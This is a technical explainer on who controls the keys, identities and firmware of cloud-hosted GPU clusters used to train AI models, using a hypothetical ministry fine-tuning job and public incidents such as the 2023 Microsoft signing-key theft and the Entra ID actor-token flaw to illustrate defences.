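# Key Management and Identity Control for Cloud-Hosted AI Compute Clusters

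## What a GPU cluster is and who has authority over it

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A network connects the servers and is fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Companies, universities and governments use GPU clusters to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and many rent them by the hour or the year from a cloud provider. Even an organisation that buys its own machines usually depends on the manufacturer for software and repairs, so several parties tend to have some authority over the same cluster.

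They exercise most of that authority through accounts and cryptographic keys. *Key management* covers a key's whole life. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists a key's generation, storage, distribution, use and destruction. *Identity control* means establishing the identity of people and programs and deciding what they may do. Both involve equipment that a cluster's ordinary users never see.

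### The parts of a cluster

The accelerator, the chip that does the calculating, is the lowest layer of the cluster. In most AI clusters it is a GPU. Besides arithmetic circuits, AI chips often carry small reprogrammable processors on the same piece of silicon. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes these processors as proprietary designs that probably handle chip management and security. They run firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions.

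A host server holds the accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and disks. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server has eight GPUs. NVIDIA's (2025) reference architecture for the DGX SuperPOD, a standard cluster design, combines 128 of these servers into a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The network between the GPUs alone needs 48 switches.

Each server also contains a second, smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets an administrator manage the server remotely even when its operating system isn't running. On one of Cisco's GPU servers, an administrator can use the BMC to choose what the server boots from, open a remote screen and keyboard, attach a virtual disk and upgrade firmware. Whoever controls the BMC can therefore replace the software underneath the operating system. NVIDIA's design puts the BMCs on a separate management network, which ordinary users have no reason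 to access.

Network cards have become computers too. The more elaborate kind, the data processing unit (DPU), has its own processors, which run in isolation from the server's main ones. *Nimbus*, a page by the GPU cloud company CoreWeave about the software it runs on its DPUs, calls the device a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer". A modern network card can encrypt data as it leaves the server, but it can also observe the data that passes through it, so trusting the card means trusting the party that runs it.

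Network cards connect the servers to the fabric, the cluster's high-speed network. On InfiniBand, a common type of fabric, a program called the subnet manager discovers the layout and does much of the configuration of the switches and cards. Oracle, which rents out GPU servers, points out that InfiniBand's designers assumed a single trusted administrative domain. That assumption fails once strangers rent neighbouring servers and fully control them.

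Shared storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, and a checkpoint can be terabytes in size. Each checkpoint is a saved state of a model in training, so copying one copies the model as trained up to that point.

*Orchestration software*, usually Kubernetes or Slurm, decides which jobs run on which machines. It is part of the *control plane*, the services that accept administrative commands and carry them out across the cluster, as distinct from the machines that do the computing. NVIDIA's design has only seven management servers, and two of them, the head nodes, do most of the administration. According to NVIDIA's administrators' guide, the head nodes store and deploy the operating system for the other machines, and the management software also handles firmware updates. An intruder who took over the two head nodes could reinstall the operating system on the other 128 machines.

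### Who runs each part

In a *managed cluster*, the cloud provider runs the control plane. In a *self-run cluster*, the organisation that uses the cluster runs the control plane, on its own or rented machines. Self-run clusters on rented machines are often "bare metal": the customer gets whole physical servers, without a hypervisor (the software with which a provider divides one machine among several customers). An on-premise cluster belongs to the customer and stands in the customer's own building or in rented space at a commercial data centre. The usual division of work looks like this:

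| Part | Managed cluster | Rented bare metal | On-premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of servers and GPUs | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Management controllers | Provider | Usually provider | Customer |
| Network cards and fabric | Provider | Usually provider | Customer |
| Storage systems | Provider | Usually provider | Customer |
| Operating system and drivers | Provider | Customer | Customer |
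| Control plane | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Jobs, data and user permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |

In all three columns the chip maker supplies the GPUs and writes their firmware.

In its managed clusters, CoreWeave runs everything needed to provide a healthy, working server, and the customer runs the jobs it schedules there. If a customer changes a component that CoreWeave manages, CoreWeave's automation reverses the change. Google Cloud divides responsibility similarly in its managed Kubernetes service. Google manages the hardware, firmware and control plane, while the customer manages its programs, data and permissions. Google's staff can enter a customer's cluster for support, and Google restricts and logs that access.

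Bare metal gives the customer much more control, but not full control. Lambda, another GPU cloud company, offers direct access to processor, memory, GPU and disk with no third-party hypervisor, but it keeps control of two other computers in each server, the BMC and the DPU. It uses the BMC to monitor the hardware and control how the server boots, and it sets up the DPU so that the customer's operating system cannot tamper with it. Who controls these components depends more on the contract than on the technology. For example, SF Compute's *Cluster Technical Requirements*, a specification for bare-metal clusters, requires BMC access and, where the fabric is InfiniBand, access to its management software.

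For on-premise clusters, NVIDIA's SuperPOD terms make the customer responsible for daily operation, while NVIDIA's staff lead the installation and provide support and updates. A customer can also build its own control plane. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker et al., 2026) describes an Austrian university cluster whose team runs its own identity service and Slurm installation, along with a control plane it wrote itself, with about 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff. That cluster is small and serves semi-trusted research users, so the staffing figure is little guide to what 1,024 GPUs and confidential data would require.

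A GPU cluster's ownership and location do not reliably show who controls it. Under one Oracle offer, the customer owns the GPUs and prepares the data centre, while Oracle manages the AI platform. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) applies the same distinction to countries, separating legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe a system and act on it).

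### Keys, signatures and certificates

In *secret-key encryption*, one key scrambles the data and restores it. Barker and Barker compare the key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe won't stop a burglar who knows the combination. Secret-key encryption is the usual way to protect stored records. Its weakness is that everyone who needs to read the data must have the key or access to a machine that will use it for them.

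*Public-key cryptography* uses a public key, which the owner publishes, and a related private key, which the owner keeps secret. Nobody can work out the private key from the public one. To create a *digital signature*, the owner applies the private key to a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the data came from the owner and that nobody has altered it since. A *signing key* is a private key whose signature makes others accept something, such as a certificate, a software update, or a token (a short-lived statement of identity that a program presents to gain access). A thief with a copy of a signing key can produce signatures that pass every check.

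To tell who signed a message, the recipient must know whose public key verifies the signature. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a *certificate authority* (CA), that a given public key belongs to a given person or machine. Suppose server X receives a signed message from server Y. X uses the CA's public key to check Y's certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the message. X needs no prior contact with Y, but it must trust the CA, because anyone who holds the CA's private key can make a valid certificate in any name.

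According to Google Cloud's *Control plane security*, each cluster in Google's managed Kubernetes service has its own certificate authority (CA), and an internal Google service manages the CA's root keys. Those keys are also present on the machines that run the API server, which receives every command to the cluster. Customers with strict requirements can use their own CA and keys instead, but they do so through Google's own key and certificate services.

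For keys this valuable, organisations often use a *hardware security module* (HSM). NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines it as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does cryptographic processing. Because the HSM does the processing itself, a program can send it data and get back a signature or a decrypted result without the key leaving the device. This protects the key from being copied, but it doesn't stop someone who has permission to use the key from misusing it.

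### To admit, to unlock, to change

Authority over a cluster comes down to three powers:

- The power *to admit* is the power to determine which people and programs can get in and what they may do there.
- The power *to unlock* is the power to make encrypted data readable, either with the key itself or with the ability to have a device use it.
- The power *to change* is the power to determine which software and firmware the cluster runs.

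Vendors divide authority over a cluster in much the same way. Oracle's *Deploy High-Performance GPU computing for Government AI Workloads* offers US agencies a private cluster and full control over its "software versions, administrative access, encryption keys, and resource sharing".

Having one power over a cluster does not confer the others. An administrator at a CoreWeave customer can add a colleague and assign a role, within limits that CoreWeave sets, but neither the administrator nor the colleague can patch the control plane. Creating an account also does not enable its user to decrypt a file that somebody encrypted elsewhere with a key the cluster does not have.

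A fraud investigation in Guam shows that a company can have the power to unlock data without having the device that stores it. Neowin's *FBI bypasses "impenetrable" encryption using BitLocker keys supplied by Microsoft* reports that the FBI seized three laptops protected by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, and read them with recovery keys that Microsoft supplied. The FBI probably had no other way to read them. An expert at another US agency had told a court in 2025 that the agency had no tools to break BitLocker, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears*.

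In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how much power a vendor can have to change its customers' machines. Over 78 minutes, the update installed itself on every online machine running the company's software, and by Microsoft's first estimate it crashed at least 8.5 million of them. heise online's *CrowdStrike outages* explains that repairing a machine with an encrypted disk required the owner's BitLocker key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* adds that some organisations could not get their keys because the outage had taken down the systems that held them. CrowdStrike could disable the computers but could not unlock their encrypted disks while they were down. On a running computer, however, the disk is already unlocked, and software as deeply embedded as CrowdStrike's can read what the computer reads.

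One power can sometimes lead to another. In the BMC, getting past the login can give an attacker the power to change the machine. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers* traces to more than a dozen server vendors. The flaw let a remote attacker skip the login and then tamper with firmware or destroy the motherboard. On 25 June 2025, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

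Eclypsium's researchers demonstrated the reverse route earlier, in 2019, with an attack they called Cloudborne. A customer renting a bare-metal server alters the BMC's firmware or adds a BMC account, then returns the server. If the provider does not reinstall the firmware, the previous customer still has access to the server when the next one rents it. Providers have defences against this. Oracle, for example, wipes and reinstalls the firmware for every new tenant.

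Someone who can decrypt a cluster's data may also be able to gain admission to the cluster. Google's managed clusters keep the certificate authority's root keys on the control plane's machines, so anyone who could decrypt those machines' data could issue certificates and enter under any name. This risk is inferred from the design, not from a known incident, but it explains why Google also lets customers encrypt the control plane's disks with their own keys.

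### The running example

A ministry in country A wants to fine-tune an existing AI model (train it further) on its own confidential records about citizens. The job will use 1,024 GPUs, or 128 servers of the kind NVIDIA describes, in a data centre in country A. A cloud provider headquartered in country B supplies the hardware and runs it as a managed cluster. The company that makes the chips and their firmware is also in country B. Some of the provider's support engineers work in country C.

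The case is invented, but companies sell almost exactly this. Oracle's *Deploy a Bare Metal GPU Cluster for AI Workloads* describes a complete cloud region that Oracle installs in a data centre under the customer's control. Whether a local building protects the ministry is in dispute. The cloud company VEXXHOST, in an article for the CNCF (the foundation that hosts Kubernetes), argues that what matters is who "can be compelled to hand over" the data, wherever the server is. VEXXHOST sells an alternative to the large foreign providers, so it has an interest in the answer. The ministry would have to ask:

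- Who can admit someone to the cluster, and can an engineer in C get in without the agreement of an official in A?
- Where is the key to the records, and can the provider use it without the ministry?
- The GPUs must work on readable records during training. Can the ministry check what software they are running before it releases the key?
- Could one person, at the ministry or at the provider, do serious damage alone?
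- Whose signature does a firmware update need, and can the ministry refuse the update or put it off?
- If a court in B orders the provider to hand over the records, does it help that the machines are in A?
- If the government of B orders the provider to stop serving the ministry, what still works the next morning?
- Would the ministry be better off running the cluster itself, given that the chips would still come from B?

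## How people, machines and jobs are identified

A command must pass two checks before a cluster runs it. *Authentication* establishes who sent the command, and *authorisation* determines whether that person or program is allowed to run it. An intruder who authenticates as a trainee gets only the trainee's permissions.

A *credential* is whatever a caller presents to prove an identity, such as a password, a token or a certificate. Someone who steals an engineer's token can act as that engineer until the token expires. Theft of the key that signs tokens is much worse, because the thief can make new ones, including in other people's names, for as long as any system accepts the key. To find out who can admit someone to a cluster, it helps to follow one job from login to data and identify who holds the signing key at each step.

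### One job on a managed cluster

To start the fine-tuning job on the provider's managed Kubernetes cluster, an engineer at the ministry in country A first logs in to an *identity provider*, a service that authenticates people or programs and issues signed statements of who they are. Kubernetes has no accounts for people. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Authenticate Users in Kubernetes* explains, it relies on an outside system to identify them, such as a certificate authority (CA), an organisation's login service or the cloud provider's own. The ministry holds the signing key for its staff's logins if it runs the identity provider itself, but the cloud provider holds that key if the ministry uses the cloud provider's login service.

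After an engineer logs in, the identity provider signs a token and sends it to the engineer's computer. The token is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of text with a digital signature at the end. A JWT normally contains the issuer (the service that signed it), the subject (the person or program it identifies), the audience (the service that should accept it) and an expiry time.

The engineer's computer sends the token to the API server along with the command to start the job. The Kubernetes documentation requires every caller to authenticate to the API server, even the agent software on the cluster's own machines, and the server treats any caller that doesn't as anonymous. According to the documentation of Dex, an open-source identity provider, the API server first checks the token's signature using public keys it has already downloaded from the identity provider. It then checks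 the expiry time, the audience and the issuer, and finally reads the user's details from the token. It doesn't contact the identity provider to confirm that it issued the token. Existing tokens therefore keep working while the identity provider is down, but a forged token with a valid signature also passes.

Most Kubernetes clusters handle authorisation with *role-based access control* (RBAC). An administrator writes a role, which is a list of permitted actions on particular kinds of object, and a binding, which gives the role to a user, a group or a program. A role might let its holders create jobs in one namespace (a named section of the cluster) and do nothing else. These rules are entries in the control plane's database, so no signing key protects them. The ministry's administrators write them, but the provider runs the database, and anyone who can write to it directly can change the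 rules.

The training job also needs its own identity, called a *workload identity*, because it will run long after the engineer's token has expired. In Kubernetes, this is usually a *service account*. The control plane signs a token for the service account, and the kubelet, the agent on each server, writes the token into the job's files and replaces it before it expires. According to the Kubernetes 1.37 announcement (Kubernetes, 2026), a kubelet can request tokens only for jobs on its own server. An intruder who takes over one of the ministry's 128 servers therefore can't use its kubelet to get tokens for jobs on the other 127.

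Administrators can unintentionally give people access to data through service accounts. Anyone allowed to create jobs in a namespace can normally run them under any service account in that namespace. If one of those accounts has access to the citizens' records, anyone who can start jobs there can read them too.

Early Kubernetes service-account tokens never expired, and the key that signed them was difficult to replace, according to AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts*, a guide to Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019) proposed tokens that work only for a stated audience and a limited time. On Amazon's service, these tokens now expire after one hour. Kubernetes can also tie a token to the job's pod, the unit in which it runs a program. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that the API server rejects such a token once the pod is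 gone. An outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time may still accept it until it expires.

The ministry's records are in the provider's storage service, outside the cluster, so the job must exchange its token for a credential that the storage service accepts. On Amazon's cloud, the job presents the token to the Security Token Service, which returns temporary credentials if the token satisfies a policy written by the customer. In an example on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, the policy names one issuer, one service account and one audience, and a token that differs in any of them fails. The job can use the temporary credentials to read the storage and ask the key service to decrypt the data, if its permissions cover both. Amazon runs the issuer and replaces the issuer's private signing key every seven days.

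In the ministry's managed cluster, the signing keys would by default be in these hands:

| Step | Credential | Holder of the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer logs in | Login token | Whoever runs the identity provider (ministry or cloud provider) |
| Server joins the cluster | Certificate from the cluster's CA | Cloud provider |
| Job identifies itself | Service-account token | Cloud provider |
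| Job reads storage and requests decryption | Temporary cloud credential | Cloud provider |

Running its own identity provider gives the ministry control over its staff's logins, but it doesn't keep the cloud provider out. The API server also accepts certificates from the cluster's CA and reads the user's name and groups from them. One built-in group, system:masters, bypasses RBAC. Anyone who can sign with the CA's key can therefore create an administrator who doesn't appear in the ministry's identity provider. In Kubernetes, the only way to cancel one of these certificates before it expires is to replace the CA. One of the provider's support engineers in country C could thus get in without the agreement of an official in A, and the obstacles are the provider's internal rules and logs.

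### The same job under Slurm

Slurm clusters usually identify people with older Unix tools. If the ministry ran its own Slurm cluster, it would keep a *directory service*, a database of users and groups that every machine consults. The engineer would connect to a login machine with SSH, the standard protocol for remote command lines. The engineer's laptop signs the login request with a private key, which stays on the laptop, and the login machine checks the signature with the matching public key. The cluster then identifies the engineer by a number, the Unix user ID. Shared storage typically uses the same number to control which files the engineer can open.

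Slurm has to carry the engineer's user ID safely from the login machine to the machine that schedules jobs, and then to the servers that run them. Most installations use MUNGE, an authentication program that runs on every machine. When the engineer submits a job, MUNGE on the login machine puts the user ID into a credential and protects it with a secret key. MUNGE on the scheduling machine checks the credential with an identical copy of the key. By default the credential lasts five minutes, and MUNGE rejects it if someone presents it a second time on the same machine.

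Any machine that can check a MUNGE credential can also make one. A cluster of 128 servers has at least 128 copies of the MUNGE key, and an intruder with full administrator rights on any one server can read the key and give Slurm commands as any user. Administrators therefore have to stop ordinary users from gaining those rights, and must replace the key everywhere after a break-in. Slurm has had a built-in alternative to MUNGE since 2023, but it also relies on a shared key.

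DHinfra.at, the Austrian university cluster, runs its own identity service. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues made one open-source program, Authentik, the sole authoritative source for users, groups and SSH keys. Researchers log in with their university accounts through ACOnet, Austria's research network. The universities still verify their own people's identities, but only Authentik records who belongs to the cluster's projects. The cluster's machines create local accounts from Authentik's directory. The team's own control plane keeps a copy of the users and groups, and Authentik notifies it of changes. A periodic check also corrects the copy and revokes the access keys of people who have left a group.

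The team rejected two designs because of how they would fail. The first ran Authentik on an outside server reached through a network tunnel. A long enough tunnel outage would have left every machine with outdated identities and blocked new logins. The second cached the directory's responses to make it faster, which would have delayed changes in group membership by minutes to hours. A researcher removed from a project could have kept access for that long.

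DHinfra.at's public web console has no credentials for the cluster. It only records requests, for example to add a member or grant SSH access, and a separate program carries out the approved ones. An intruder in the console could not steal any cluster credentials, but one who could also falsify the stored approvals might get the program to act. The use of a single service account to start all the AI models through Docker looks riskier, because Docker is container software whose background process has full administrator rights on the server. For that reason, the team doesn't let users' own jobs run through Docker. On any cluster that uses MUNGE, an intruder who took over such a service account could read the shared key.

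If the ministry ran Slurm on rented bare metal, it would take control of the identity keys, but they would still be stored on the provider's machines. The provider usually keeps control of each server's management controller (BMC), so it could restart a server with different software and read the MUNGE key from an unencrypted disk.

### Certificates for jobs

Kubernetes' service-account tokens are *bearer tokens*, which means anyone who has a copy of one can use it. A job must send its token to every service it deals with, and each of those services could then impersonate the job elsewhere. Limits on audience and lifetime reduce the danger, but the Kubernetes project acknowledges that none of them is a complete defence.

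A certificate avoids the problem because the job never sends its private key. The job signs fresh data with the key at the start of each connection, and the other side checks the signature against the certificate. Kubernetes 1.37, released in August 2026, has a stable feature called Pod Certificates that automates issuing and renewing certificates. When a job starts, the kubelet generates a private key and requests a certificate from a signer, a program that acts as a CA. If the signer approves, the kubelet writes the key and certificate into the job's files, and it repeats the process before the certificate expires. Certificates last at most 91 days, but the limit will be 24 hours for any signer that the project later builds into Kubernetes.

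Pod Certificates does not yet include a built-in signer, so a customer has to install one. That can be an advantage for the ministry, because it could choose a signer that keeps the CA key out of the provider's control. The job's own private key is less well protected, because the kubelet generates it and an administrator of the server could therefore copy it. For maximum security, the announcement recommends generating that key inside the job or in a hardware security module (HSM) instead.

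Certificates are more useful when different clusters and clouds agree on what to call a job. SPIFFE, an open standard, provides the names. Each job gets one that resembles a web address, such as ministry.example/records/fine-tune, in a certificate or a token. SPIRE, the standard's reference software, issues them in these steps:

1. An agent on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central SPIRE server, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed or with a security chip.
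2. A job asks the agent on its machine for an identity. It needs no password to do so.
3. The agent gathers facts about the job from the operating system and from Kubernetes, such as its namespace and service account.
4. If the facts match an entry that an administrator has registered, the agent hands over a short-lived certificate signed by the SPIRE server.

The SPIRE server holds the CA key for one *trust domain*, which here would be ministry.example. The ministry could run that server in its own building and set up its databases to accept the identities it issues, whichever company's cluster the job runs on. However, the agent gathers its facts on a machine that the provider runs. If the provider falsified them, SPIRE would issue a genuine certificate to the wrong program. According to the announcement, Kubernetes is expected to include a SPIFFE signer eventually.

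### Partition keys on the fabric

GPUs exchange messages too quickly for a token check on each one, so the fabric separates customers by cruder means. On InfiniBand, this is usually the *partition key*, a 16-bit label that, despite its name, is not used for encryption. Fifteen of the bits identify a partition, which is a group of ports that may exchange data. The remaining bit marks a port as a full or limited member. Limited members can reach full members but not each other, which suits a storage system shared by several customers.

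Every packet contains the label in readable form. The receiving network card discards a packet whose label doesn't match its own table, and switches can do the same. The subnet manager, the program that configures the fabric, writes those tables, so an attacker who learns another customer's label gains little without also being able to change the tables. But a bare-metal customer has full control of a server and might tamper with its network card. A careful provider also filters packets at the switches, which customers can't access, and sets a separate management key so that other programs can't reconfigure the fabric.

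Whoever runs the subnet manager can put any server on the fabric into the ministry's partition by changing the configuration, without a signature from the ministry or anyone else. In a managed cluster, the provider can make this change.

### Letting the customer hold the control plane's keys

By default, the Kubernetes API server reads its signing key for service-account tokens from a file when it starts. *Support external signing of service account tokens* (Kubernetes, 2019) acknowledges that anyone with privileged access to the server's disk could copy the key, and proposes moving it to an external signer, such as an HSM. The API server sends the signer the contents of each token and gets back a signature, but never the key. The feature became stable in version 1.36, according to the April 2026 release note (Kubernetes, 2026).

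External signing protects the key from theft but not from misuse. The API server still writes the contents of every token, so anyone who controls it can request a signed token in any service account's name. The signer is also a new point of failure. While it is down, the API server can't issue tokens, and if the API server restarts during the outage, it won't come back up. On a cluster with one-hour tokens, jobs would start to lose access within the hour.

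An organisation that runs its own control plane can choose its own signer, but the customer of a managed cluster can use only what the provider supports. According to Google Cloud's *About GKE control plane authority*, customers of GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, can supply the signing key for service-account tokens and the cluster's CA, along with three lesser CAs that secure traffic inside the control plane. This option is available in all of Google's regions, but customers can set it up only when creating the cluster.

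When a customer uses its own certificate authorities and keys in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), the keys stay in Google's key service, in an HSM if the customer wishes. According to Google Cloud's *Run your own certificate authorities and keys in GKE*, the customer gives GKE's service agent, an account that Google operates, permission to sign with them. Google can then sign without asking each time, until the customer withdraws the permission. Google doesn't stop a customer from deleting a key that the cluster is using, so a customer can disable its own cluster by mistake.

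The customer mainly gains a record of the signatures that create certificates. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* shows how to match a certificate's fingerprint to the log entry for the signature that created it. A certificate with no matching entry would be a sign of forgery. An engineer in country C who obtained a certificate this way would leave a trace that the ministry could find, but the ministry would be relying on logs that Google's systems produce.

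In Google's default arrangement, each cluster has its own CA, so stealing one cluster's CA key gives an intruder no access to the others. Google Cloud's *Cluster trust* also describes the root keys as non-exportable, which is hard to reconcile with the copies Google Cloud distributes to the API server's machines.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

Security engineers often warn that whoever holds an issuer's signing key can impersonate anyone. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 came close to demonstrating this when it used a signing key Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge login tokens and read other people's email. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts that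 investigated major cyber incidents.

Microsoft counted 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

A stolen 2016 key should have been useless for this purpose, partly because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company still replaced its consumer login system's keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage. Nothing alerted staff to the age of the active keys.

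The key should also have worked only for consumer email, because Microsoft had a separate login system and separate keys for organisations. At customers' request, the company had set up a common address that listed the public keys of both systems. It had not adequately updated the software that its own services and its partners used to check tokens, so some applications, including email, accepted either kind of key for an organisation's account. The key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The security company Wiz concluded that the key could have signed tokens for many other types of application.

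The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems on 15 June 2023, and a detection rule they had written raised several alerts the next day. The rule used a mailbox-access log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft invalidated the key in late June.

It is still not known how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It knew that the same group had entered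 its corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer from a company it had bought, but it had no logs to connect that break-in with the theft. It also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

The warning about signing keys needs qualifying, because the holder of a key can impersonate only those identities that some service will accept on the strength of that key. Microsoft intended its key to cover consumer accounts, but in practice the key was limited only by the checks its services happened to make. On the ministry's cluster, the key for service-account tokens works on the API server and on any cloud service whose policy names the cluster's token issuer. A thief could use the key only on those services, and only with the permissions of the account in the forged token.

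### A flaw that needed no stolen key

Two years later, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to impersonate almost anyone in Microsoft's login system for organisations, now called Entra ID, without stealing a key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes the flaw, officially numbered CVE-2025-55241. It affected every *tenant* (one organisation's separate section of the service), except probably those in Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions of the service for particular countries or governments. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates its severity 10 out of 10.

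The flaw involved actor tokens, which Microsoft's own services use to act on a user's behalf when they call one another. Entra ID signs the actor token, but the service that holds it then names the user in an unsigned outer token. The Azure AD Graph API, an older Microsoft service, verified the actor token's signature but didn't properly check which tenant the token belonged to. An attacker could therefore have used a valid token from a test tenant to act as an administrator in another organisation's tenant.

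Actor tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them sooner. They bypassed the customer's own login rules, and Microsoft didn't log when it issued them. An attacker could have read a tenant's directory without leaving any record in the tenant, although changes would normally have appeared in its audit log. The readable data included any BitLocker recovery keys stored in Entra ID, so an authentication failure could have exposed the means to unlock disks.

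Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused it. In a public notice quoted by SecurityWeek, the company told customers that they didn't need to do anything. That was accurate, because the flaw was entirely in Microsoft's software and no setting in a customer's tenant could have prevented the attack.

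The national clouds were probably out of reach from the public cloud because they have their own signing keys. Mollema had no access to them and couldn't test this, but a service rejects a token signed with a key it doesn't recognise, even if it fails to check the token's organisation. The ministry would get the same protection from an issuer with its own key. A separate contract or a separate building would not provide it if the issuer were still shared.

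Kubernetes has a feature called impersonation, which lets administrators and support tools act as another user to investigate problems. It requires a permission but no signing key. Until recently, anyone who could impersonate a user could do everything that user could do. With a feature that reached beta in version 1.36, a support tool needs one permission to take on the identity and another for each kind of action, according to Kubernetes. The ministry should check who has impersonation rights as carefully as it checks who holds the keys.

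### Remedies

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the large cloud providers how they protected their login systems, and recommended measures that at least one of them already used. Several make a signing key harder to steal or less valuable to a thief:

- *Isolated storage.* The provider keeps signing keys in HSMs or similar systems that release as little as possible. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be practical at the largest scale.
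- *Automatic rotation.* The provider replaces keys often, for example monthly, and monitors the process. A 2016 key would have been worthless by 2023.
- *Narrow scope.* The provider uses different keys for different customers, so that a thief who steals one can imitate only one customer's users.

Other measures make forged or stolen tokens fail. Google has redesigned its system to rely where possible on *stateful* tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them and looks up later. A forged token has no entry, even if its signature is valid. The method doesn't work for outside services that only use a cloud provider's logins. Amazon avoids bearer tokens in its main request system by having the caller sign each request with a key derived for a narrow purpose. The signature authorises only that request. Oracle gives every customer a key pair for signing requests. Google's database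 would stop forgery, which matters because the 2023 attackers had no need to steal a token. Signed requests mainly stop the theft and reuse of credentials.

Some of these measures would not have stopped the attack that Mollema discovered. Keeping the signing key in an HSM or replacing it daily would have made no difference, because Microsoft's own system issued the actor token. Separate keys for each customer would have helped if each service had accepted only the key of the customer whose data the caller requested. The Board also recommended that all of a provider's services check tokens with the same software, which would have made it harder for an older service to omit a check.

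The Board also asked NIST to cover attacks on cloud login systems better in its standard catalogue of security controls. In December 2025, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published draft guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse.

Microsoft has adopted several of the recommendations through its Secure Future Initiative. In September 2024 it reported that its consumer and business login systems now kept their signing keys in HSMs and replaced them automatically. In April 2025 it reported that a single, hardened software kit was checking 90% of the Entra ID tokens for its own applications. The actor token flaw was found three months later in an older Microsoft service. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the initiative. Microsoft has since restricted actor tokens for that service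 to its own internal systems, but according to Mollema it has not said how many of its services still use them.

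## Where encryption keys are kept

The ministry's training job has a temporary credential that the storage service accepts when it requests the citizens' records, but it still needs a key to decrypt them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM all encrypt stored data by default on most of their services, according to Rogers's *Key players* (2025), an analysis published by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. The provider also keeps the keys unless the customer arranges otherwise.

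### One checkpoint and 1,025 keys

Cloud services normally use two levels of key, an arrangement called *envelope encryption*. A *data key* encrypts the data, and a *root key* encrypts the data key. Encrypting a key with another key is called *wrapping* it, and decrypting it is called *unwrapping* it. Vendors have other names for the root key, such as master key or, in Microsoft's documentation, key encryption key.

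Suppose the ministry's job saves a checkpoint of four terabytes as 1,024 shards, or pieces, of about four gigabytes each. The services encrypt it in these steps:

1. The storage service asks the provider's key service for a data key for the first shard.
2. The key service generates a random 256-bit key and returns two copies of it, one readable and one wrapped with the root key.
3. The storage service encrypts the shard with the readable copy, erases that copy, and stores the wrapped one next to the shard.
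4. The two services do the same for the other 1,023 shards, with a new data key each time.

To load the checkpoint, the storage service sends each wrapped key back to the key service. The key service checks that the caller has permission, unwraps the key and returns it. The storage service then decrypts the shard and passes it to the job.

The root key encrypts only 1,024 data keys of 32 bytes each, or 32 kilobytes in all, so it can stay inside an HSM that would be far too slow to encrypt the four-terabyte checkpoint itself. If the ministry wants a new root key, the key service needs to rewrap only those 32 kilobytes. Changing the root key wouldn't help if a data key had already leaked, because that data key would still decrypt its shard.

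A thief with one data key can read one shard, but someone who can get the key service to unwrap keys can read all 1,024. Destroying the root key makes all 1,024 unreadable.

### Who keeps the root key

The default is a *provider-managed key*, a root key that the provider generates, stores and uses without any work by the customer.

A *customer-managed key* still depends on the cloud provider. The customer creates the root key and decides which programs may use it and when to replace it, but does so through the provider's key service, and the key usually stays in the provider's equipment. Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Cloud-Native Key Management Right for You?* (2025) points out that customers of such services generally can't take part in generating the key or watch the provider do it. The provider also owns the HSMs' top-level keys, so customers depend on its internal controls to prevent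 misuse. The rules for deleting a key vary by provider.

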